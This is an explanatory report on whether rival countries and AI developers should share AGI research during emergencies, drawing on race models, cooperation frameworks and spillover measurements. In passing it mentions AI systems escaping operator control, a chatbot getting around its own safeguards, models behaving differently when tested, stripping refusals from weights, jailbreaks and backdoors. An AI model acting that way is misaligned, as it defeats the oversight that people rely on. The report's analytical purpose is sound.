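# Sharing AGI research across borders as a response to emergencies

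## What can be shared, between whom, and in which emergencies

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Companies in several countries are trying to build it, and the leading ones are in the United States and China. These companies and their governments have reasons to keep what they learn to themselves. But an AI system that does harm in one country may come from a laboratory in another, and the engineers who know how to stop it may work for a competitor. Sharing AGI research across borders as a response to emergencies means giving some of that knowledge to a foreign government, company or laboratory, even a rival, because the harm would be worse without it.

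Sharing AGI research can mean anything from making a phone call to handing over a complete model. Many disputes about whether to share are really about which of these is on offer, so the terms need careful definition.

### The terms

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines AGI in much the same way and adds that such a system would be highly autonomous. It is debatable whether the strongest systems of late 2026 already qualify. The answer matters less for emergencies, since attackers used a model well short of AGI to run largely automated cyberattacks in 2025. Since September 2026, the US government has called AI in general "super intelligence", or SI, a term that *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) attributes to President Trump. Researchers use "superintelligence"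 more narrowly, for a machine far beyond human ability at any mental task.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Its weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. Training adjusts these numbers, which set how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its maker's permission or alter it, for instance by training it to stop refusing dangerous requests. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, especially anything dangerous, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test.

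A safety result is a finding or technique whose main use is to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, and a capability result is one whose main use is to make them more powerful. A result can have both effects. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers and training then rewards the model for the kind they prefer. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives this as an example of a safety technique that also improves performance. Such side effects, called capability spillovers, make it harder to share safety research without also sharing capability gains.

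### From a warning to a joint laboratory

The things one party can hand to another run roughly as follows, from those that give away least to those that give away most.

1. A warning is the bare news that something has gone wrong or soon will. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants the new US-China incident channel to carry prompt warnings from either side about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).
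2. An incident report adds what happened and how. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, gave a detailed account of the automated cyberattacks of 2025, for which attackers had misused its model. Defenders can learn from such an account, and so can the next attacker.
3. An evaluation method is a way of finding out whether a model is dangerous. Britain's AI safety institute built a software framework for this, Inspect, and a Singaporean foundation built another, Project Moonshot. An international network of such institutes used both in a pilot testing exercise.
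4. A safety technique is a way of making a system less likely to do harm. The best precedent between enemies is nuclear. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation. Early versions, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons.
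5. A capability result makes the recipient's own systems stronger. In 2015 Kaiming He's team at Microsoft Research Asia, an American company's laboratory in China, published deep residual networks, a design that let researchers train networks with many more layers than before. Developers in every country took it up.
6. Weights hand over the finished product. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published those of its V3.2 model in 2025, for anyone to download, and no publisher can call such a release back.
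7. Joint development gives away the most, because the partners see the failures and working methods on the way to the product as well as the product itself. The nearest large example lies outside AI: ITER, an experimental fusion reactor for which rival powers share the cost and the engineering. It is nine years behind schedule.

This order is a rule of thumb with exceptions. Evaluators often want to know the most a model can do, so they look for ways to improve its performance, and those methods are useful to anyone. Telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers have since written the instruction into their products. An evaluation method can therefore be more useful to a rival than a safety technique. Conversely, the weights of an old model that everybody has overtaken reveal very little. Some of what weights contain can also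 leak without the weights themselves, through distillation, in which a weaker "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger one.

### Who shares, and how closely

Bucknall and colleagues use "coordination" for parties that agree on an aim and then pursue it separately, "collaboration" for parties that do the work jointly, and "cooperation" for either. The Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024 was an act of coordination, because ministers from 27 countries and the European Union affirmed a common intent about the design and use of AI but did not commit to any joint work. The American and British AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, collaborated when they examined OpenAI's o1 model together before its release. Coordination requires little trust, since no party has to give another access to its work, but it also transfers little knowledge. An emergency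 probably calls for both: a common rule about when to raise the alarm, and engineers who can talk to each other once it has been raised.

Academics and companies in rival countries already share far more with each other than their governments do. American and Chinese academics collaborate more than those of any other two countries, and since 2017 China has been the Americans' largest foreign partner in AI safety papers, although most American work in the field has no foreign author. Companies have traded knowledge through joint ventures and foreign laboratories. This arrangement is poorly suited to emergencies because professors, who publish freely, seldom have a frontier model's weights or the records of its use, and the companies that do have them answer to governments that barely cooperate.

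### Emergencies that AI causes

An AI emergency is an event in which an AI system causes, or is about to cause, serious harm faster than ordinary procedures can handle. People find loss of control the hardest kind to define. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a definition in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, to limit its planning to catastrophes. But a policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) said the term covers a "very wide spectrum", whose mild end includes a chatbot getting around one of its own safeguards.

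For sharing purposes, loss of control is best defined as an AI system acting against its operators' wishes when they cannot readily stop it. Under a stricter definition, which waits until control is beyond recovery, a warning would come too late to be of much use. The developer holds most of the needed knowledge, because it has the weights, the training records and the results of earlier tests. Governments and companies wherever copies of the system run need that knowledge, as do other developers whose models came out of similar training. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that detection relies on developers' own testing and monitoring, with limited checking by outsiders, and that no clear thresholds exist for when an incident should set off an emergency response. A foreign government therefore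 depends on a company it cannot inspect to notice the problem and report it.

When AI runs a cyberattack, the knowledge needed to respond is split among several parties. The model's developer can see the attackers' instructions, the victim has the traces of the break-in, and the software's maker can write the fix, which everyone running that software needs quickly. New models have also changed who knows about vulnerabilities. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, reports a rise of over 1000% in vulnerabilities found in some critical software. People with access to such a model know of weaknesses that others will learn of only when someone exploits them. In July 2026 the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies use frontier models to find, confirm and fix such flaws. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, describes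 its scope as American critical infrastructure, though hospitals and banks abroad run much of the same software.

When a model helps someone try to make a biological weapon, the details of that help are themselves dangerous to share. Several developers now report that their evaluations no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse. A developer can look up what a user asked and what the model answered, but only a weapons specialist can judge whether the answer would have worked, and many of these specialists work for governments under secrecy. Firms that make DNA to order know who has been buying what. Health authorities and DNA suppliers in every country need to hear of an attempt, but not which step the model solved for the attacker. A careless incident report would reveal that step to everyone who read it.

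### Emergencies in which AI is part of the response

AI can be useful in emergencies it did not cause, such as pandemics and floods. Early in 2020, the London laboratory DeepMind used its protein-prediction system to publish likely structures for several proteins of the new coronavirus, which laboratories elsewhere could use to study the virus. In a pandemic, an AI developer has the model, hospitals and public laboratories have the samples and patient data required to use it, and the countries with the outbreak need the results. In a flood or storm, the developer of a forecasting model may be able to predict the water level days ahead, but local hydrologists know the river and its dams, and the civil protection service has to decide whom to evacuate.

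Most places hit by a disaster will need to use another country's computers. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate by the United Nations' scientific panel on AI that the United States has roughly 75%, and China 15%, of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers.

A developer that offers help in a natural disaster has no failure of its own to admit, so it has one less reason to stay silent. The commercial value of its research and the possibility of misuse are still reasons not to share. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the report of that name, states that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have misuse potential. A tool that speeds up vaccine development may be among them. It also isn't always clear at first what kind of emergency is happening. An outbreak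 could be natural or an attack that AI made possible, and doctors will need help before anyone knows which.

### The case for sharing and the case against

Harm from AI easily crosses borders, and the evidence is often scattered. The developer of a misused model may be in one country, the attackers in another and the victims in a dozen more, each with only part of the evidence. Sharing remedies can also protect the laboratory that shares them. A laboratory that has already fixed a fault gains no further protection by withholding the fix, while a laboratory without it may cause an accident that harms both. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) refers to "areas of mutual interest" and compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on safety information. It adds that a few conspicuous accidents anywhere can turn the public against a technology everywhere.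 Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei were among the contributors, so these views do not come only from outsiders. However, the claim that much of this sharing comes at "little to no competitive cost" is a judgement, and nobody has measured that cost.

A sceptic can accept all of this and still refuse to share. The first dangers Bucknall and colleagues list are that joint safety work may make everyone's systems more powerful or, worse from the leader's point of view, help a rival's systems catch up. Joint work can also expose secrets. Researchers need detailed knowledge of a country's digital infrastructure to estimate what an AI-run attack would do to it, and few governments would give an adversary that knowledge. A malicious partner could plant a backdoor, or hidden way in, in jointly built software. Even an honest warning about an unrepaired flaw can help an attacker as well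 as a defender. The comparison with aircraft makers is weaker here because Boeing and Airbus compete under courts and regulators that can punish either of them. States have no such authority above them, and if relations worsen after an exchange, the recipient keeps what it learned.

### A short timeline

Governments took up the subject late. AI was not on the agenda of a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents until 2023, and most of what governments have done since then is coordination.

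- November 2023: 28 countries, the United States and China among them, and the European Union sign the Bletchley Declaration in England.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold a dialogue on AI in Geneva.
- May 2024: Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union issue the Seoul Ministerial Statement.
- November 2024: The American and Chinese presidents agree to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control.
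- January 2025: An international group of scientists publishes the first *International AI Safety Report*.
- February 2025: France hosts the AI Action Summit in Paris.
- April 2025: Scientists from rival countries meet in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research.
- July 2025: Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization.
- February 2026: India hosts the AI Impact Summit.
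- June 2026: G7 leaders meet AI executives at Évian, where incident sharing is among the subjects.
- July 2026: The United Nations holds its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all 193 members.
- July 2026: Twenty-nine countries sign the agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization.
- September 2026: The United States and China agree on a dialogue and an incident channel, for "SI" in the White House's wording and for "AI" in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

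## Whether sharing makes a race between developers safer or more dangerous

Developers in a race are tempted to skimp on safety, because precautions use up time and computing power that could go into a stronger system. Sharing a result changes the gap between developers, and therefore how strong that temptation is. Economists and political scientists have studied this with simple mathematical models. The models don't capture exactly how laboratories behave, and their numbers are only illustrations, but they show which assumptions an argument for or against sharing depends on.

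### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c - s, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's system is switched on. It works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 - s. A team gets 1 if it wins and its system works, 1 - e if a rival's system works, and 0 in a disaster. The number e measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

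Now take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just under s - D. Its system would then work with a probability of about s - D, so that is what it can expect to get. If it accepts second place instead, it can expect (1 - e)s. Overtaking therefore pays only if s - D is greater than (1 - e)s, which is the same as saying that s is greater than D/e. The leader wants to win and also wants its system to work, so it takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the follower to overtake:

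s = D/e, or s = 1 if D/e is greater than 1.

A larger lead lets the leader take more precautions. With e = 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses s = 0.5. If it shares a capability result that cuts the lead to 0.2, it chooses s = 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. Sharing also hurts the follower, which is still in second place but now behind a less cautious leader. Its expected payoff falls from 0.10 to 0.05.

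Armstrong and colleagues list "sharing technologies or discoveries" among the things that could reduce enmity, and in their model lower enmity always makes the race safer. But by their formula, sharing that halves the lead must also halve enmity, from 0.8 to 0.4, just to keep the race as safe as it was.

More competitors usually make a race more dangerous. When capabilities are public, the leader responds only to the runner-up, and a larger field is more likely to have a close runner-up. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries.

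### Who should have a safety technique

Sharing a capability result changes how far ahead the leading developer is, while sharing a safety technique changes how much progress a developer must give up to be safe. Armstrong and colleagues hold that second quantity fixed in their model. The following extension of the model is this report's own.

Suppose a new technique halves the performance that a team has to give up for safety. A team that knows the technique scores c - ks, with k = 0.5. The lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.8, so without the technique the leader would choose s = 0.25. The leader's limit is still the point where the follower does equally well by overtaking and by accepting (1 - e)s, but the technique changes how far the follower has to cut its safety to win.

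| Who knows the technique | Safety at which the follower could just win | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | s - D | D/e = 0.25 | 75% |
| Both teams | s - D/k | D/(ke) = 0.50 | 50% |
| Leader alone | ks - D | D/(k - 1 + e) = 0.67 | 33% |
| Follower alone | (s - D)/k | D/(1 - k(1 - e)) = 0.22 | 78% |

A follower that invents the technique should share it with the leader, because this raises the leader's safety from 0.22 to 0.50 and more than doubles the follower's own expected payoff. A leader that invents it should keep it, because sharing would lower the leader's safety from 0.67 to 0.50. On these assumptions, safety research should go to whoever is ahead, whereas most proposals for helping other countries would send it the other way.

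But this ranking assumes that the loser never deploys its system. In reality, the second-best laboratory also releases its models. Suppose that the loser deploys its system after the race, that a failure of either system is a disaster, and that the two fail independently. Suppose also that the loser, no longer in a hurry, gives up a fixed 0.4 of performance for safety. Its safety is then 0.4 without the technique and 0.8 with it. If the leader keeps the technique to itself, the chance that neither system fails is 0.67 × 0.4, or 27%. If the leader shares it, the chance is 0.50 × 0.8, or 40%, so sharing is safer under these assumptions.

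This calculation assumes that the teams don't think about the second deployment while they race. If they do, the case for sharing gets stronger. A follower without the technique would have a new reason to win, because the leader's safer system would then be deployed second. To stay ahead, the leader would have to cut its safety to 0.5, and the chance that both systems work would fall to 20%.

Whether sharing is safer depends largely on what the follower does with the technique. If it releases the system it rushed to build during the race, that system's safety is 0.13 when only the leader has the technique and 0.10 when both have it. The chance that both systems work is then 9% with secrecy and 5% with sharing, so secrecy is again safer. Sharing also loses its advantage if the follower would have been very careful anyway, giving up more than 0.75 of performance for safety. The case for sharing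 is strongest when a rival will deploy regardless, has stopped racing for the moment, and would use the technique to make its system safer.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also consider races in which overall safety depends partly on the loser's precautions. They find that the race becomes more dangerous the more safety depends on the loser, because each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions and so takes fewer of them.

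### Knowing how far a rival has come

A developer can reveal how capable its systems are without sharing any techniques, for example through an incident report or a joint evaluation. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that such knowledge can be harmful. In their model, the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, because no team can then tell whether skipping safety precautions would be worth the risk.

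It is less clear whether teams that know their own strength should also know their rivals'. With e = 0.8 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the model gives two teams a 63% chance of disaster when each knows only its own capability and 59% when everything is public. If capabilities range from 0 to 2, so that skill matters more than corner-cutting, the figures are 27% and 35%. When teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take big risks, so a reckless winner is likely only if both teams are weak. When everything is public, even two strong teams will take big risks if they are closely matched.

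In this model the team with the higher score always wins, but Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. Their version gives the same formula, D/e, when luck plays no part. With enough luck, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless a small lead is still likely to decide the race. In their main simulation, the switch comes at about the point where a performance lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time. When that lead wins less often, openness helps because a team that can see it is far behind stops taking risks to catch up.

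Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By the time the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had built 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Honest disclosure might have prevented some of this buildup. But the launch of Sputnik, which showed publicly that the race was close, made the United States hurry. Emery-Xu and colleagues sorted four such cases into the categories of their model after the fact, so the cases illustrate the model but don't test it.

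Rivals may also want to know whether the other side has slowed down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that would each stop if the other did. If a firm takes too long to notice that its rival has stopped, both may race forever, which makes disaster certain. Instant detection prevents this. But if the firms trust each other only moderately, detection that is faster but not instant can make things worse at first, because each firm would rather wait for the other to stop. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds that models kept hidden inside a company make mutual restraint harder to sustain, since a firm can build a large lead before its rival can respond. Proof that a rival has paused is therefore more likely to slow a race than news that it is close behind.

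### When catching up makes a rival safer

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader always becomes less careful as a follower gets closer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, shows that this need not happen when developers can wait and learn. In each round of its model, a developer can use the technology immediately or wait to understand it better. A developer that knows more can get the same performance with less risk.

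A desperate laggard may be more dangerous than an equal. If enmity between the two sides is high and the laggard's crude AGI has a fair chance of winning, the laggard will deploy it. Sharing research could make this race safer by helping the laggard catch up, so that it can compete with a version it understands. But if enmity is moderate, or the laggard is too weak to win with a crude AGI, helping it catch up adds risk. Nobody has a way to measure enmity, so it is hard to say which case applies to a particular pair of countries.

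Stafford and colleagues also find that a safety result can backfire even if it adds no capability. In one example, where enmity is low (0.3) and one player is ahead, neither player uses the most powerful version of the technology if it causes a disaster in more than about 20% of attempts, but both use it if the figure is below about 17%. A safety technique that cuts the risk from 21% to 16% therefore increases the overall danger, because both players start using something they had left alone. Stafford and colleagues conclude that researchers should sometimes hold back a small safety advance until they have a large one. The effect is weaker between bitter enemies, who are already more willing to use the dangerous version.

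*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, is more encouraging about safety research. In its model, danger arises when capability exceeds a safety threshold that rises at a steady pace. The faster the threshold rises, the more easily rivals can sustain restraint, though even very fast safety progress does not rule out a race. Unlike in the earlier example, safety progress is continuous, and firms can choose to keep capability level with it.

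Sharing can also be part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another preliminary draft, bases its bargain on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power. In the model, each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, and in return the laggard stays out of the race for the most powerful AI. If either breaks the deal, the race resumes. Money would not work as well, because the laggard knows in advance that the leader would have no reason to keep paying once it was far enough ahead. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard able to rejoin the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

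When the benefits of ordinary AI progress are large, this bargain works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard falls within a narrow range. In one example, it works when the laggard is two discoveries behind. With a gap of one, the laggard would rather race, and with a gap of three, the leader would rather stop sharing. The laggard also has to give up on ever taking the lead, which a government that hopes to lead the world in AI would find hard to accept.

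### The argument for keeping a lead

The best-known case against helping China catch up comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In a 2024 essay, he wrote that in the race to AGI, "the free world's very survival will be at stake." The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". The incident channel that the administration later agreed to with China is compatible with this aim, since a government can warn a rival of an accident and still try to stay ahead.

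In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) set out the argument for racing before they attack it. The argument assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first gains a "decisive strategic advantage" (enough power to dominate everyone else), that it would be terrible if a hostile state gained that advantage, and that other states are racing or soon will be. If all this is true, each side should race whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign payoffs of 3 each if both hold back, 2 each if both race, and 4 for a country that races alone while the other gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race and end up worse off than if they had both held back.

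They reply by changing the payoffs. Because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, from loss of control to preventive war, they lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. They also doubt that the winner could dominate its rivals, who might steal its weights, imitate its models or sabotage its data centres, so they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. With these numbers, racing is no longer always better than holding back, but it is never worse. If the rival holds back, either choice brings 3. If the rival races, racing brings 1 and holding back brings 0.

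The payoffs alone therefore don't defeat the argument for racing, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on much more than their order. Their case rests more on the claim that a country can make its rival less likely to race by holding back, because the rival then has less to fear. They also mention in a footnote that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. If so, anyone who believes that a race carries a serious risk of extinction should prefer losing to having both sides race, which makes racing the worse choice even against a rival that is certain to race.

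A supporter of racing can answer with the formula of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a bigger lead makes the leader safer. But the leader in that model can use its lead only for safety, while a real company can also use it to develop new products or get further ahead. The lead in the formula, D, is also measured from the nearest competitor. For an American laboratory, that may well be another American laboratory, in which case keeping results from China does not widen the lead.

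Supporters of racing also say that safety researchers need the most advanced models, both to study and to use as assistants, so a slowdown would delay safety work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of models before the next one arrives. Tests for dangerous behaviour are also of little use if competition keeps a developer from stopping when a model fails them. Some safety work does require the newest models, but it doesn't require developers to replace them as fast as possible.

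Rivals may not be bound to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no real race to AGI had begun, because governments were investing relatively little, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. Such evidence quickly goes out of date. Later nonbinding statements by company leaders suggest that they would rather slow down but don't trust each other to do it. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would favour a pause if every competitor joined in, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said that such a deal would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh report that by September Amodei was calling for developers to pace frontier development, with support from Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk. Critics objected that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in front.

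Some experimental evidence suggests that fear of losing intensifies a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, better-paid, unsafe kind. Their unsafe choices came partly from what the opponent did and from fear of falling behind; a taste for risk alone did not explain them. But the risk in this experiment fell only on the person who took it, while an AI disaster could hit both sides. People playing a game also may not behave like governments.

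A large lead may also frighten the country that lacks it. *Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a short forum post, argues that rivals may strike a front-runner before it becomes unbeatable, and that they should instead build a shared programme under joint oversight. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise recommend joint work on safety techniques and on preventing misuse, and ways to check that each side keeps its promises. They do not ask the leader to share the methods that make its models powerful. A government that wants to stay ahead could accept much of what they recommend, provided it could tell which safety results also add capability.

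### An emergency that lasts days

These models describe developers that decide how careful to be while a race is still open. If an AI system escapes its operators' control and several countries need a remedy within three days, the main worry about sharing, that the follower will use the shared research to overtake the leader, matters much less. Nobody can train a new frontier model that quickly, and both sides settled long ago how safe their existing systems are. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams reach the dangerous outcome by gradually cutting their precautions in response to each other, which would also take longer than three days.

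Their assumption that only the winner's system can fail is also wrong in such an emergency, because the failing system is already running, perhaps in several countries, and may belong to the follower. This is close to the case above in which the follower has stopped racing and uses a safety technique to make its own system safer, so sharing reduces the risk for both developers.

Other differences between the models and reality make sharing less attractive. In the models, a disaster is equally bad for everyone, but a real accident may cripple one country's hospitals and leave its rival untouched, so the rival has little selfish reason to help. Everyone in the models also knows what a technique does, whereas engineers in an emergency may not know whether a remedy works or what else a competitor could learn from it.

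A warning about one faulty system will hardly affect the leader's advantage after the emergency ends, but a copy of the leader's weights could eliminate that advantage. The models of long races therefore still apply to anything the recipient can keep using after the emergency.

They also apply to promises of help made in advance. In the first example above, with a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chose s = 0.5. A further extension of the model assumes that everyone knows foreign help will rescue one failed system in ten, and that a rescued system is worth as much to its owner as one that never failed. The follower can then take almost no precautions and still have some chance of success. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.4, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 54%. If help rescues one failed system in five, the chance is 48%, but it would have been 40%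 if the leader had kept its safety at 0.5. Developers regain the incentive to be careful if they get nothing from a failed system after its rescue.

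## Which results give a rival an advantage

A government considering whether to share AI research with a rival has to ask how the rival could use it after the emergency. Who produced the research is a poor guide to this, because a paper by a company's safety team may include a technique that makes any model stronger, and a well-informed rival may already know everything in a paper on making models stronger. Bucknall and colleagues therefore sort safety research by what it would reveal.

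### Four risks and four kinds of work

Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint work could make AI more powerful everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose secrets about something other than AI, or let a partner do harm. A country that wants more powerful AI for itself would object to sharing the gains, and so might anyone who thinks such AI is dangerous whoever owns it. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the first risk could also be a reason not to do the research alone. The first two risks can occur separately. If two laboratories discover something together, both improve, but the gap between them may stay the same. If the leader explains a method it has used for years, the rival gets closer, but the best system in the world gets no better.

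Bucknall and colleagues look for these risks in four kinds of work where countries already cooperate or experts have urged them to: verification research, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. Verification research seeks ways to check claims about AI systems, such as how much computing power a developer used. Protocols are written procedures and definitions, and infrastructure means the computers and software that researchers use.

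| Kind of work | Makes AI more powerful everywhere | Helps the rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Lets a partner do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal: it confirms claims about a system and doesn't improve the system | Minimal: the parties can check only properties that all of them know about | Minimal to moderate: checks built into chips may require details of the chips, though some methods avoid this | Minimal to moderate: a partner could hide a way to fake compliance, but open development helps others find it |
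| Protocols | Minimal: they write down existing knowledge | Minimal: the parties can stick to what they all know | Minimal: they draw on widely known facts and can avoid security matters | Minimal: nobody handles an AI system, though states have used standards to serve their own interests |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: general tools can help capability research, but aren't critical to it | Minimal to moderate: a rival can use the tools too, but sharing them makes this easier to notice | Moderate: building on national systems may reveal how those systems work | Moderate: a partner could misuse shared computers or plant a backdoor |
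| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate: some include ways to get more out of a model, but direct capability work adds far more | Minimal to moderate: a rival could learn those ways and apply them to its own models | Moderate: tests about weapons or cyberattacks contain specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: a set of questions offers little opening, but access to a model offers more |

Verification and protocols are rated easier to share because both mainly involve things the parties already know. But a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification can reveal properties that its developers hadn't noticed, and an inspector who counts the chips in a data centre also sees how the owner guards it. Some evaluations, meanwhile, are easy to share. A test of whether a model makes biased statements requires no secret knowledge, unlike a test of whether it can attack a power station. A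 government should therefore rate the particular result it might share and use the table only as a starting point.

These ratings are expert judgements. Bucknall and colleagues give reasons for them but no measurements, such as how often each kind of joint work has strengthened a rival. They also say they did not investigate the benefits of cooperation, so an exchange with a low rating may still achieve nothing. No rating is higher than moderate, partly because the four kinds of work they rated don't include techniques that change how a model behaves, which engineers would most want in many AI emergencies.

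### What rivals think they can discuss

When their governments aren't talking, academics and former officials from rival countries sometimes hold unofficial meetings, which diplomats call track II dialogues. At one, Western and Chinese academics identified verification as a possible subject for cooperation.

Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, warn of two kinds of leak at such meetings. "Proliferation" spreads knowledge of how to build AI systems with more offensive or dual-use capabilities. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" reveals what one side's systems can do. Disclosure of this kind probably deserves its own category, which Bucknall and colleagues don't give it because their risk of exposing secrets concerns technologies other than AI. For example, an engineer who asks an oddly specific question about models that copy themselves may have seen one do it. In some of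 the race models described earlier, knowing how close a rival is makes disaster more likely.

One topic Guest and Williams suggest is what each country has learned from regulating AI. Sharing this carries little risk of either leak, because it concerns rules more than models, but it would do little to help an engineer trying to stop a runaway system.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines "areas of mutual interest" as research products and information that it would be in developers' own interest to share widely. The first example is a risk threshold, a level of danger at which a developer must act, such as the point where a model can substantially help people carry out cyberattacks. The contributors also think a country may want to tell others when it finds that a new system could help criminals around the world. But they warn that methods for drawing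 more dangerous abilities out of a model could be too sensitive to share.

The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, instead defines the category as work on which developers can collaborate with "minimal downside risks", and its summary adds "at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property". A valuable remedy would pass the 2025 test but fail this one if a laboratory lost something by giving it to a rival but was still better off than if the rival's system went on doing damage.

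Both editions list certain risk evaluations among the promising areas and cite Bucknall and colleagues in support, although that paper rated evaluations as harder to cooperate on than verification or protocols. Bengio and several of his co-authors on the paper also contributed to the Consensus, so the Consensus does not independently confirm the paper's ratings.

### Capability spillover

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, mentioned earlier, is the standard example of capability spillover. It starts with a model that has learned to predict text. People compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the better one. A second model, called the reward model, then learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. In the usual version, if answers A and B have scores a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

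1 / (1 + exp(b - a)).

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives A about 88%. The original model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the original model's weights so that its answers score higher.

This procedure makes a model more cautious if people pick the less harmful answer, and a better assistant if they pick the more useful one. A developer that learns the procedure to improve safety can therefore use it to make a more capable product. How much a rival gains also depends on what it already knows. Developers everywhere now use some form of this method, so explaining the basic idea would tell a rival almost nothing new, but a large collection of carefully judged answers could still be valuable.

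Spillover can change the result of the race model in the previous section. In that model, when a leader with a lead of 0.2 shared a technique that halved the penalty for being safe, its safety fell from 0.67 to 0.50. If the technique also made the follower more capable and cut the lead to 0.1, the leader's safety would fall to 0.25.

### Attempts to measure it

The direct way to measure spillover is to train two copies of a model, one with the safety technique and one without, and compare their general abilities. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues studied a related question, whether more capable models also score better on safety tests. They gave 26 chat models 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and language. Their measure of general capability was the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then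 calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on this measure and their ranking on each safety test, where 1 means the rankings are the same and -1 means they are reversed.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
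| Three jailbreak tests | It resists tricks for getting around its safeguards | -0.28 to -0.43 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | -0.67 |
| WMDP, biology part | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | -0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other. By this standard, MT-Bench, which is meant to measure alignment with human preferences, is hard to distinguish from a capability test. Ren and colleagues found that about half of the safety tests they examined were closely tied to capability. Such tests make it easy to present capability gains as safety progress, which the researchers call "safetywashing".

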